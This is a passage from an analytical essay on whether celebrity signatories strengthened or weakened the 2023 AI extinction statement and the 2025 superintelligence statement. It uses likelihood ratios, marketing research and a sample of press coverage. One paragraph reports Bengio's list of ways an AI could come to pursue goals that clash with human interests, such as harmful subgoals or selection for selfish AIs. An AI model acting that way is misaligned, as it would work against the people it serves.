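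The political theorist Laura Montanaro takes such doubts seriously but doesn't think they settle the matter. In *Who Elected Oxfam?* she calls people like Bono self-appointed representatives, who can help democracy when they speak for people whom decision-makers neglect but may undermine it when they speak for people who already have plenty of influence. By this standard, a film star has a better case when speaking for people worried about superintelligence than when speaking for other film stars, at least while AI companies have more access to governments than the worried public does. Monbiot's complaint still has some force. Anyone can sign the 2025 statement, so famous signatories don't keep others off the list, but reporters have room to name only a few people and will rarely choose someone unknown.

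Most of the artists did not need to represent anyone else, because a person who says "I don't agree to this" speaks for herself. But Joseph Gordon-Levitt made a claim about the public when he wrote, "Most people don't want that," and a poll is a better way to check that claim than a list of famous people.

The institute published a poll with the statement. Transformer reported that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted it developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Just 5% favoured unregulated development. These figures support the statement but not everything its backers have said. Gordon-Levitt's complaint was mostly about ordinary AI products, not superhuman AI. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans in a new poll did not want a race to superintelligence. He probably subtracted the 5% from 100, which would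 count people who had no opinion or would be happy with regulated development as opponents of a race.

Polls therefore measure consent better than signatures do, even if those who commission them sometimes exaggerate the results. But signatures complement polls, because many poll respondents have barely thought about the question before and will never hear of it again, whereas a signatory has taken a public position that reporters can ask about. Famous names can also get people to read a poll. Transformer, for example, put Meghan Markle and Steve Bannon in its headline and the 30% figure directly underneath.

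The objection that artists have money at stake is weaker here than elsewhere. A financial interest is a reason to doubt someone's testimony that a technology is dangerous, but people who stand to lose from the technology should be among the first asked whether they consent to it. A homeowner's objection to a new motorway still counts if the road would lower the value of her house, although it isn't evidence that the motorway's bridges will collapse.

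### Signatures as evidence about the danger

The arguments so far don't bear on whether superintelligence would kill anyone. A signature is evidence of danger only if the person is more likely to sign when the danger is real than when it isn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and a reader who sees the name should multiply the odds of danger by that ratio.

These figures are illustrative. Suppose an expert has a 30% chance of signing if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 3. For an actor, the chances are 12% and 10%, a ratio of 1.2. A reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9.

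| Who has signed | Odds that the danger is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| An actor | 1.2 to 9 | 12% |
| An expert | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| An expert, and an actor who judged independently | 3.6 to 9 | 29% |
| An expert, and an actor who only follows experts | 3 to 9 | 25% |

About six actors would be needed to match one expert, since 1.2 to the sixth power is almost exactly 3. Even this assumes that the six decide independently, which is hard to believe when they have all read about the same few scientists. In the last row, the actor signs 60% of the time when he sees that an expert has signed, without ever looking into the argument. He is as likely to follow an expert who is wrong as one who is right, so his ratio is 1 and his name adds nothing, no matter how many actors like him sign.

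Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that opinions which depend on one another can still count as extra evidence, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. An actor who relies on experts would add some evidence if he questioned several researchers and signed only if their answers were good, because he would then be more likely to sign when they were right than when they were wrong.

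Experts influence each other as well. Three experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27 if they were independent, but the researchers on these lists have often read the same papers and each other's warnings, so the real figure must be lower. Readers also see who signed but not who refused, and four signatures from five actors asked would be stronger evidence than four from five hundred.

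An actor's name may still change what people believe about the danger by getting them to read an expert's warning. Suppose 1,000 people all put the risk at 10%, and 100 of them would read the warning anyway and raise their estimate to 25%. If the actor's name leads another 200 to read it, they should raise their estimate to 25% too, even if the actor only followed the expert and added no evidence. The name has no such effect on people who don't read the warning.

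## The case that famous names weaken an expert warning

Very few commentators have objected to the actors, musicians and royals who signed these statements, so the case that famous names do harm rests mostly on research about other subjects and on complaints about open letters in general.

Kinsey Schofield, a talk-show host, made the plainest attack on a famous signatory. On the day the Future of Life Institute released the superintelligence statement, she told Panahi (2025) on Sky News Australia that she didn't care what Prince Harry thought about artificial intelligence. Technology outlets were gentler. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* introduced his comment with "Even Prince Harry has something to say about AI", and TechSpot wrote that "even" he and Meghan felt strongly about the subject. The tone of both articles seems mildly amused,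 but neither suggested that the couple made the scientists less believable.

Schofield can ignore Prince Harry and still listen to Geoffrey Hinton. The prince's name harms the warning only if it lowers her opinion of Hinton or of the list as a whole, so the argument depends on that effect.

### Dilution

Marketing research suggests how a weak name could make a whole list less impressive. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies comparing people who put packages together with people who judged them. Presenters tended to add up the parts of a package, so they included everything good they had, while judges tended to average the parts, so a mildly good item next to a very good one lowered their opinion of the package. In one study, presenters chose to spend extra money to make a set of products look more expensive, but the set looked cheaper to judges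 as a result.

The marketing site ConversionXL lists some of the packages: an iPod with or without a free song, a $1,750 scholarship with or without $15 for textbooks, and a $750 fine with or without two hours of community service. Someone who averages the parts will think the fine with community service is the lighter punishment, although it is the heavier one.

Suppose readers rate each signatory's credibility from 0 to 10. Ten experts rated 8 have a total of 80 and an average of 8. Adding ten celebrities rated 3 would raise the total to 110 but lower the average to 5.5. An organiser who goes by the total will be pleased with the longer list, but a reader who goes by the average will trust it less. Hardin was going by the total when she praised the superintelligence statement's "remarkably broad coalition".

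Celebrities make up less than half of real lists, however, and the size of the effect depends on which names a reader sees. The table uses the same ratings and gives every non-celebrity a generous 8.

| What the reader sees | Names | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts | 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| Ten experts and ten celebrities | 20 | 110 | 5.5 |
| The whole extinction statement list in October 2024, with 5 artists | 690 | 5,495 | 7.96 |
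| The people in the 2025 press release, with 4 artists and 2 royals | 25 | 170 | 6.8 |
| A headline with only Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |

Five artists among 690 names barely dilute an expert warning. Dilution becomes a serious worry only when organisers or reporters single out the famous names, as the institute did in its press release and Gizmodo did in its headline.

The averages would also fall less if readers gave celebrities less weight than experts. The theory allows this, because Weaver and colleagues describe a weighted average. If each celebrity in the second row gets a fifth of an expert's weight, the average is 7.2 instead of 5.5. If readers ignore the celebrities entirely, it stays at 8.

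*Top 10 Reasons*, a follow-up to the 2012 paper, found the same pattern with separate arguments for a single conclusion. Presenters added mildly persuasive reasons to strong ones, and their audience found the message less persuasive than the strong reasons alone. This is the closest of these experiments to a mixed list of signatories, who, unlike products in a box, could each be right or wrong independently of the others.

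Another follow-up, Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, helps to explain why an organiser might miss the problem. It used examples such as a CV listing jobs at Goldman Sachs and the Railway Credit Union. Across four studies, people averaged the items' values when they judged one package alone but added them when they compared two side by side. Most newspaper readers see only one list, so they should average. An organiser deciding whether to invite actors will probably compare the list with and without them, and the longer list will look better.

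Readers don't seem to judge a list of signatories only by averaging their credibility. If they did, adding a respected professor rated 7 would weaken a list of people rated 8, and the ideal statement would have one signature, from whichever scientist the public trusts most. But one scientist might be a crank, and readers are surely more impressed when hundreds agree. The extinction statement was also meant to correct the impression that only a handful of people were worried, which one very credible person could not do. Readers probably add in some respects and average in others, and research on iPods and CVs can't establish how they judge actors listed beside computer scientists. Experiments on trust in scientists are more relevant.

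The paradox also applies only to names that readers regard as mildly good. If a reader dislikes a signatory, that name lowers their opinion of the list whether they add up their impressions of the names or average them.

### Cheap signatures

In 2023 the technology writer Daniel Jeffries described AI warnings as a "status game". If he is right, people sign because it makes them look thoughtful and important and requires almost nothing of them. An actor, for example, can be listed beside Nobel laureates by sending an email.

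Signatures that take little effort are weak evidence, because people will sign whether or not they have looked into the danger. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, an expert had a 30% chance of signing if the danger was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't, a ratio of 3. Suppose the wish to look good adds 30 percentage points to both. The chances become 60% and 40%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A reader who started with a 10% belief that the danger is real should now move to about 14% instead of 25%.

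The actor's chances rise from 12% and 10% to 42% and 40%, so the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.05. This is a much smaller loss, because the actor's signature was weak evidence to begin with. The concern is therefore the damage to the experts' signatures. If readers see pop stars on a list and conclude that signing has become fashionable, they may wonder whether the scientists signed for that reason too.

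I don't think that conclusion would be fair to most of the scientists, since an actor's reasons for signing say very little about Hinton's.

 

Hinton had also given up his job at Google earlier in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the harm AI might do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

Signing took other experts as little effort as it took any actor. Two days after the extinction statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, thought that all three belonged "in the same bucket" of serious risks, and paid too little attention to the word "extinction". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he concluded that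 he should learn not to sign group statements.

The sentence he misread was only 22 words long, so a signatory with expertise in a neighbouring field may still not have thought hard about the text. By contrast, Stephen Fry's comment on the superintelligence statement showed that he knew what he was signing.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, criticised the experts for signing a warning without acting on it. If the signatories believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the three writers argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination. Since none of this was happening, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off.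 The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun made a similar complaint in 2025, when he called Dario Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it.

A chief executive who signs a warning about AI and keeps building it may still be sincere. He might think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe but keep going because he expects less careful competitors to take his place, which may be a bad reason but can be a sincere one. Still, the complaint points to a better way to judge signatures, by what each person has done besides signing. By that standard, an actor who has campaigned on AI for a year has shown more commitment than a professor who has only signed.

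### Political identity

Famous people's politics are often well known. Most voters wouldn't recognize a computer scientist's name, but many Americans know at once whether they are on Steve Bannon's side, and those who aren't may reject a statement he signed before reading it.

Reporters noticed the politics of the 2025 list. Futurism's *Steves Unite* called some signatories "right-wing media voices", such as Bannon and Glenn Beck, and others "left-leaning entertainers", such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Gizmodo placed Bannon and Beck on the opposite side of the political divide from Susan Rice.

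The best reply is that the names were meant to offset one another. O'Brien called the signatories "politically and geographically diverse". They include Beck and Bannon as well as Rice and the Sussexes, so Republicans and Democrats who distrust some of the signatories can find others they may trust. This mix also makes the statement hard to dismiss as one party's project, and agreement between usual opponents suggests that they aren't just repeating a party line.

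Whether a politically balanced list of signatories raises trust depends on how much people dislike their political opponents. Suppose a reader's trust in a statement rises by 1 point for each political ally who signs and falls by *d* points for each opponent. With one conservative signatory, trust rises by 1 among conservatives and falls by *d* among liberals. If one liberal also signs, the total change for both groups is 1 − *d*, so everyone's trust rises by half a point if *d* is 0.5 and falls by 1 point if *d* is 2.

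At *d* = 1 the two names cancel out, but the organiser may still be better off than with only one of them. Opposition from a whole party can block a law, so it may be worth giving up some enthusiasm on one side to avoid hostility on the other.

A post on Celebitchy, a gossip site friendly to the Sussexes, shows how one reader reacted to both kinds of name. The writer ended a list of signatories with Bannon's name and put an expletive in the middle of it, but went on to support the statement and say that governments should regulate AI. Bannon's presence evidently irritated the writer, but not enough to outweigh the Sussexes' names and the writer's existing fear of AI. One blogger's reaction isn't enough to estimate the value of *d* for the American public.

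Names from one side can also offset names from the other only if readers see both. Sky News Australia's summary of Schofield's interview mentions Prince Harry, Meghan and more than 700 other public figures, but not Bannon or Beck. A conservative who heard about the statement from this summary could easily have missed the people the institute had recruited to reach conservatives.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who opposed the 2025 statement, has warned about a related danger, negative polarisation, in which people take up a position because their opponents hold the opposite one. Once that happens to AI safety, a good argument from the wrong person can make matters worse. Ball was discussing AI bills, not celebrities. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was real, but thought it unreasonable to ask people to keep quiet about superintelligence because somebody might make the subject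 partisan. His answer is a good defence of speaking plainly, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to put at the top of a list of signatories, since an organiser can speak just as plainly without Bannon.

### The executives and the text

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement objected mainly to the company executives who signed it. The Los Angeles Times quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that for someone in Sam Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". A product that might end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to customers and investors.

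The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz said that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that the publicity might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. He offered no evidence of a link, but the executives' names made it easy to believe. The newspaper noted that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation before, and had then been given a say when politicians wrote the laws. The Center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding.

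Others thought the warning distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker's examples of present harms were algorithmic harm, exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use. Dan Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to people shouting "hold me back!" in a fight they didn't want, though he told the magazine most signatories meant well.

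Lazar and colleagues were wary of executives who wanted "to both profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters", and thought that the regulations these executives favoured would entrench their power. They also objected to who was missing from the signatories, whom they called an "AI power list", and wanted more attention for groups that had long warned about AI's effects on society. They thought the list too narrow, which is nearly the opposite of the dilution argument. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such systems, a question close to the superintelligence statement's later condition of public support.

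The Columbia Journalism Review likewise traced the warnings' credibility problem to industry leaders, whom critics accused of exaggerating the threat to seem all-powerful and responsible. An organiser who accepted this criticism would have had more reason to remove Altman's name than Grimes's.

Some critics objected to the warning itself, so more credible signatories would not have satisfied them. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he really respected Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. A professor of AI writing for Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* called the signatories some of the most reputable scientists in the field, but complained that such a vague sentence was bound to cause alarm and said its authors should explain how extinction could happen.

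The main critics of the 2025 superintelligence statement also attacked its text. Ball thought that any real policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign". As Mowshowitz describes the objection, preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it would leave companies free to build ordinary AI.

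The requirement to show that superintelligence was safe before building it bothered Ball most, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who supposed that the institute had included the condition as a compromise to please people like Ball. Supporters answered the demand for a workable policy by saying that a statement of shared concern could come first, and none of these arguments depended on who had signed.

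Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) was more hostile than Ball. Its author considers it humanity's cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children" and predicts that a Western ban would move research to China, rogue states and criminals. He or she could have mentioned a pop star to make the statement seem silly, but named only Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell as signatories.

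Warnings without famous signatories can also be ridiculed. In 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the leading companies had no idea how to create superintelligence. He called the people involved "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". The employees had the inside knowledge that actors lack, and Newport treated it as a reason to distrust them.

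### Damage from the pause letter

Mowshowitz says the pause letter of March 2023 "weakened the impact" of the extinction statement released two months later, which he considers far better. If he is right, either the letter's demands or its signatories could have caused the damage.

He blames the letter's demand for a pause, which he says opponents still hold against people who never wanted one. Later coverage gives him some support because it associated the letter with this demand. A 2025 headline in The Decoder called the Future of Life Institute "the AI Pause group", and the Mindplex essay cited the pause's failure as a reason to expect the new statement to fail.

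The signatories may also have damaged the earlier letter's credibility, most obviously Elon Musk. After he signed, the press reported that he was backing a ChatGPT competitor called TruthGPT, and a cynical reader could conclude that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. The Los Angeles Times then mentioned his signature on that letter near the start of its report on the extinction statement, which reminded readers of him as they learned of the new warning. False signatures had also made the letter look careless.

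It is hard to say how much harm any of this did. On the day of the extinction statement, the Distributed AI Research Institute recirculated its response to the pause letter, which suggests that critics saw the two texts as part of one campaign. But their complaints about present harms and corporate power applied to the extinction statement anyway. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed the pause letter in March but did sign the extinction statement in May, so the letter had not deterred the signatories the Center most wanted.

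The demand for a pause seems a likelier cause of any damage than the signatories, because people could still mock the idea years after they had forgotten most of the names. Musk's signature probably added to the damage, but he is a businessman, not an actor or a musician.

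## How the press reported the signatories in 2023 and 2025

Most people who heard of the two statements probably read a news report rather than the list of signatories. Whether famous names weakened the warnings or brought them new readers therefore depended on which names reporters mentioned.

A sample of launch coverage gives a rough idea of those choices. It has 11 reports on the extinction statement and 12 on the superintelligence statement, from wire services, general news outlets, the technology press and entertainment or culture outlets. Nearly all appeared on launch day or soon after, and each wire text counts once, however many outlets reprinted it. The sample is small and not random (it leaves out The Guardian and NBC News, for example), so a difference of one or two reports between the years means very little.

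### Who the headlines named

Seven of the 11 headlines from 2023 attributed the warning to people from the AI or technology industry. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) was the most specific. The New York Times headline over Roose's report used "Industry Leaders", as did Waite's *AI is an extinction-level threat, say industry leaders* (2023) in the culture magazine Dazed. TheWrap and the Los Angeles Times used "AI leaders". The other two were TNW's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) and the Popular Science headline, which used "Big Tech".

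Three more headlines referred to "experts". They were the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, The Business Standard's *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, a Reuters reprint, and *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press (AP) report by O'Brien. Only Uproxx, a music and culture site, led with an artist. Its headline, published a day after the launch, began with "AI Enthusiast Grimes".

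Four headlines from outside the sample fit the same pattern. The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on ‘Risk of Extinction’* and MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) used the same two labels. Fortune's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) and Music Business Worldwide's *100+ CEOs and scientists, including ChatGPT boss Sam Altman, warn* both named Altman. Music Business Worldwide chose him over Grimes even though it is a trade publication for the music industry.

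The Center for AI Safety headed its own press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". None of these 15 headlines put scientists first, unless "experts" means scientists. The only signatories named in any of them were Altman and Grimes.

In 2025 headline writers named far more people. Four of the 12 headlines led with Prince Harry: the one on the AP text by O'Brien as Fortune printed it; Fortune's own report by Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*; The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*; and the one on Gizmodo's article. *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), from AFP in SpaceDaily, led with an unnamed group. That headline is misleading because "AI giants" usually means the companies, which had not signed.

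Stephen Fry was the only artist named first in a headline, in PC Gamer's *One thing most of us seem to agree on*. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak came first in Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI ‘superintelligence’*. Two headlines led with AI researchers: SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) and The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. TechSpot's headline used the phrase "public figures including AI godfathers". The remaining two headlines mentioned no signatories: Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) and CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*.

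| Feature of the report | 2023 (11 reports) | 2025 (12 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline leads with AI or industry leaders | 7 | 0 |
| Headline leads with "experts" or AI researchers | 3 | 2 |
| Headline leads with Prince Harry | 0 | 4 |
| Headline leads with an actor or musician | 1 | 1 |
| Headline leads with Wozniak, "celebrities" or "public figures" | 0 | 3 |
| Headline mentions no signatory | 0 | 2 |
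| Entertainment, music or culture section or outlet | 3 | 0 |
| Quotes the statement in full | 11 | 6 |
| Quotes an artist who signed | 2 | 4 |
| Quotes a named outside sceptic | 3 | 0 |
| Names an AI researcher who signed, other than a company head | 9 | 9 |

Steve Bannon and Meghan are less prominent in the sample than the coverage might suggest. Neither comes first in any of the 12 headlines, though Bannon appears in five. Outside the sample, Bannon came first in Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* (2025), and Meghan came first in Transformer's headline. Two further headlines put Prince Harry first, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and The National's *Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon sign petition* (Combs, 2025). Prince Harry did much more to win headlines for the statement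 than the artists who signed. Apart from Fry, the only artist in any of the 12 headlines is will.i.am, who is third in The Independent's.

No headline in the 2023 sample named a researcher, but four in 2025 mentioned Hinton and Bengio or the "godfathers" of AI, so celebrities did not push the scientists out of the headlines. The increase may be partly because Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

The 2025 headlines didn't name the company heads, who hadn't signed. O'Brien reports that Max Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers without expecting them to sign. In May 2023 Altman had just testified to the Senate and met President Biden, so he was already in the news. In both years editors seem to have picked the signatories their readers would recognise. Without Prince Harry, the 2025 headlines would probably have led with Wozniak, Richard Branson or Bannon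 more often than with Bengio.

Outlets also give the same text different headlines. In 2023, Insurance Journal ran a Reuters text as *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI*, while The Business Standard's headline for it mentioned only "Experts". In 2025, CBS News ran the AP text as *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, and Daily Sabah ran AFP's as *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. Prince Harry comes first in three, four or five headlines, depending on which versions the sample includes. The web address of the Los Angeles Times report contains a different headline from the one on the page, about whether the warning is "a marketing ploy".

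### Artists in the text

In 2023 the AP, Reuters, the BBC, The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times did not mention Grimes. Reporters who did mention her often treated her as an oddity. TheWrap explained why she was on the list, and TNW named Altman, Microsoft's chief technology officer "and, err, the musician Grimes". Outside the sample, Level Man's *AI Leaders and Academics Decide, Way Too Late, That We Might Have Doomed Humanity* described the signatories as industry people, researchers "and one celebrity", who had signed "for some reason". DW named her last. The warmest treatment was in Dazed, where the line under Waite's headline put Grimes ahead of Altman and Hinton and counted all three among "350 experts".

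By 2025 it was normal for reports to name artists, and 11 of the 12 did, all but SiliconANGLE's. Reporters were still amused, but mostly by the mixture of people. Gizmodo called the signatories "ragtag", and PC Gamer thought they would make "quite a dinner party list". Neither outlet mocked the artists for knowing too little. PC Gamer called Joseph Gordon-Levitt's comment "rather astute" and told readers how to sign. It is easy to joke about why a single pop star is on a list of computer scientists, but that may be harder when the list also includes a prince, a papal adviser and a retired admiral.

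Reporters also treated the mix of signatories as a political story. CyberScoop's headline presented the list as a sign of "growing mainstream concern", the conclusion Tegmark wanted people to draw, and The Independent put his remark about nerds directly under its headline. Semafor linked Bannon's signature to unease about technology on the far right. Reuters made a similar point about the populist right, according to the Greek news site Proto Thema (2025).

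Modern Diplomacy introduced the signatories as "U.S. right-wing media figures and global tech pioneers", which leaves out Susan Rice, the Sussexes and the religious leaders. It then listed Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among the "tech luminaries". The institute's mix of names was meant to keep the statement from looking like a conservative project, but a liberal who read only that opening would probably have taken it for one.

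Most reports that named artists also named researchers. In each year, nine reports named at least one AI researcher who had signed and did not run a company. The exceptions in 2023 were TheWrap and Uproxx, which mainly cover entertainment. In 2025 they were PC Gamer, The Independent and a three-paragraph item in Semafor. The Independent is the clearest case of famous people displacing scientists, because it is a general newspaper and ran the story in its technology section. Besides Tegmark, who organised the statement, it named six signatories. Three were artists and none was an AI researcher, although it mentioned "leading computer scientists" as a group.

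A more important omission is that only one report in the sample, from SiliconANGLE, mentioned the two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who signed, while eleven named an artist. TIME, which is not in the sample, named one of the two employees, Leo Gao of OpenAI. An employee who publicly calls for a ban on what their company is trying to build is risking their job, and knows more about the work than any actor. By the reasoning about likelihood ratios, Gao's signature should change a reader's view much more than will.i.am's. Readers would have learned more about the danger if the reports had given Gao some of the space they gave to artists.

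### What reporters quoted

All 11 reports from 2023 quoted the extinction statement in full, but only six of the 12 from 2025 did the same for the superintelligence statement. If the six reports without a full quotation had been distributed at random among all 23, there would have been only about a 1% chance that all six were from 2025. The 2025 statement is just eight words longer, so length alone can't explain the difference.

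Six of the twelve 2025 headlines led with Prince Harry, Fry or "celebrities". Three of those six reports included the full statement, as did three of the other six, so the sample doesn't support the idea that celebrities took space from the statement. The extinction statement was perhaps easier to quote in full because it was one plain sentence with no conditions.

Most reporters who paraphrased the 2025 statement conveyed its demand. Only Semafor left out both conditions for lifting the prohibition, but AFP changed the first. Its story, as published in SpaceDaily, describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", in quotation marks, as if from the letter. Under that wording, a company could decide for itself that its system was safe enough. The statement people signed leaves that judgment to scientists by requiring a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence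 will be safe.

Reporters quoted artists a little more often in 2025, probably because the institute had collected comments for them to use. Nolan quoted Fry, Gizmodo quoted Yuval Noah Harari, and the AP and PC Gamer quoted Gordon-Levitt. In 2023, O'Brien had to ask Bill McKibben for a comment, and McKibben replied by email that after the failure to heed early warnings about climate change, it would be smart to think this one through. The AP called McKibben a writer, although the Center lists him as a scholar. Uproxx also quoted Grimes, but only on AI copies of her voice.

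The 2023 reports explained the danger better. The BBC listed possible disasters from the Center's website, such as people using drug-discovery tools to build chemical weapons or becoming completely dependent on machines. DW listed four ways that, according to Bengio, an AI could come to pursue goals that clash with human interests: somebody could instruct it to do harm, its makers could specify its goal badly, it could adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal, or competition between AIs could favour the more selfish ones, much as natural selection does in animals.

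None of the 12 reports from 2025 has a comparable explanation. Several list the worries in the statement's introduction, from economic obsolescence to extinction, but none gives an argument that software could kill everyone. Here too, the organisers' choices probably mattered as much as the celebrities. The Center had described its scenarios on its website and published a summary of Bengio's views before the launch. The institute gave reporters a list of concerns, a poll and a set of short comments.

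The famous names also brought little coverage to the poll. Six reports began their headlines with Prince Harry, Fry or "celebrities", and of these only Nolan's gave the poll's figures. Three of the other six reports gave them. Gizmodo cited a Pew Research Center survey instead of the poll.

Three reports in 2023 quoted sceptics by name. The BBC quoted Yann LeCun, who said that AI researchers mostly respond to such prophecies by "face palming". It also quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford. Renieris, a critic of the warning, was the only person in the report to raise the artists' own grievance, complaining that many AI tools "free ride" on human experience, including art and music. The Los Angeles Times and Popular Science quoted people who suspected marketing or hype.

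No report in the 2025 sample quoted a sceptic by name, though some reporters raised doubts themselves. Engadget said AI had so far proved useful only for a narrow range of tasks, and Nolan noted that experts disagreed about when superintelligence would arrive and whether current technology could achieve it. The difference between the years could be chance. If three reports quoting sceptics were distributed at random among the 23 in the sample, all three would fall in the 2023 group about 9% of the time. The Decoder, which was outside the sample, mentioned a complaint by LeCun in 2025.

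If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is that critics in 2023 mainly attacked company heads for hyping their own products, and those people did not sign the 2025 statement. The institute instead quoted earlier warnings by Altman, Elon Musk and others beside the statement. Gizmodo made clear that they had not signed. The Daily Beast said only that the statement "includes remarks" from them, so some of its readers may have thought they had signed.

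The famous signatories did not prompt these reporters to look for someone who thought the list was silly. That is mildly reassuring for the organisers, though reporters on the first day often have time for little more than reading a press release and making a few calls.

### The Associated Press report

Many outlets reprinted the AP's 2025 text, which is about 915 words long. The table counts its opening sentence under famous signatories because that sentence begins with Prince Harry and Meghan and ends with Bannon and Glenn Beck.

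| What the words are about | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Famous signatories | 293 | 32% |
| Actors and musicians, included in the row above | 88 | 10% |
| The institute, its aims and the pause letter | 208 | 23% |
| Hype and scientific debate, with Tegmark's reply | 156 | 17% |
| AI researchers who signed | 107 | 12% |
| The statement and its introduction | 106 | 12% |
| The companies it was aimed at | 45 | 5% |

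Famous people got nearly three times as much space as researchers, but the actors and musicians among them got slightly less than the researchers. Most of their 88 words are about Gordon-Levitt. O'Brien's AP article quoted his complaint about AI products but left out the next sentence, in which he used "superintelligence" loosely. PC Gamer and TIME kept that sentence. AP readers therefore did not see him get the definition wrong, but they may not have understood how junk content related to the ban.

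O'Brien had also written the AP's 2023 report on the extinction statement, so the two reports can be fairly compared. Of the 2023 report's roughly 755 words, 77 (10%) cover McKibben, the same share that covered the actors and musicians in 2025. About 140 words (19%) cover David Krueger, the researcher who had proposed a one-sentence statement. He said that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction, and that scientists hesitated to speak because they didn't want to seem to claim that AI was conscious or magical. He added that an AI system doesn't need to be self-aware to threaten humanity.

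No researcher makes an argument like that in the 2025 text. Stuart Russell defends the statement as a modest request for safety measures, while O'Brien mentions Bengio and Hinton mainly for their prizes. Tegmark is also a scientist, but he talks mostly about strategy. The additional space given to famous people goes to royals, businessmen, commentators and former officials, and none of it goes to artists.

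O'Brien's 2025 article says more about hype than the 2023 one, which gave unnamed critics one 39-word sentence. O'Brien wrote that AI companies sometimes inflated what their products could do, citing an OpenAI researcher who said ChatGPT had figured out unsolved mathematical problems when it had only found answers already online. Tegmark replied that much was overhyped but that AI had still advanced faster than most people predicted. The passage is about the companies rather than the signatories, and it does not suggest that Prince Harry or Fry made the warning less believable.

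Many readers never reached the passage, because it starts about 60% of the way through and editors who need a shorter story usually cut from the end. In Fiji, FBC News' *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) ran under "Entertainment" and ended at will.i.am, leaving out Gordon-Levitt's comment and all the doubts. It kept the whole statement, Russell's comment about extinction and the sentences on Bengio and Hinton. The section a story runs in seems to depend more on the editor than on the article. An Irish site filed the same agency's text as FBC under world news, as *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI ‘superintelligence’*, and Free Malaysia Today (2025) filed AFP's text under leisure.

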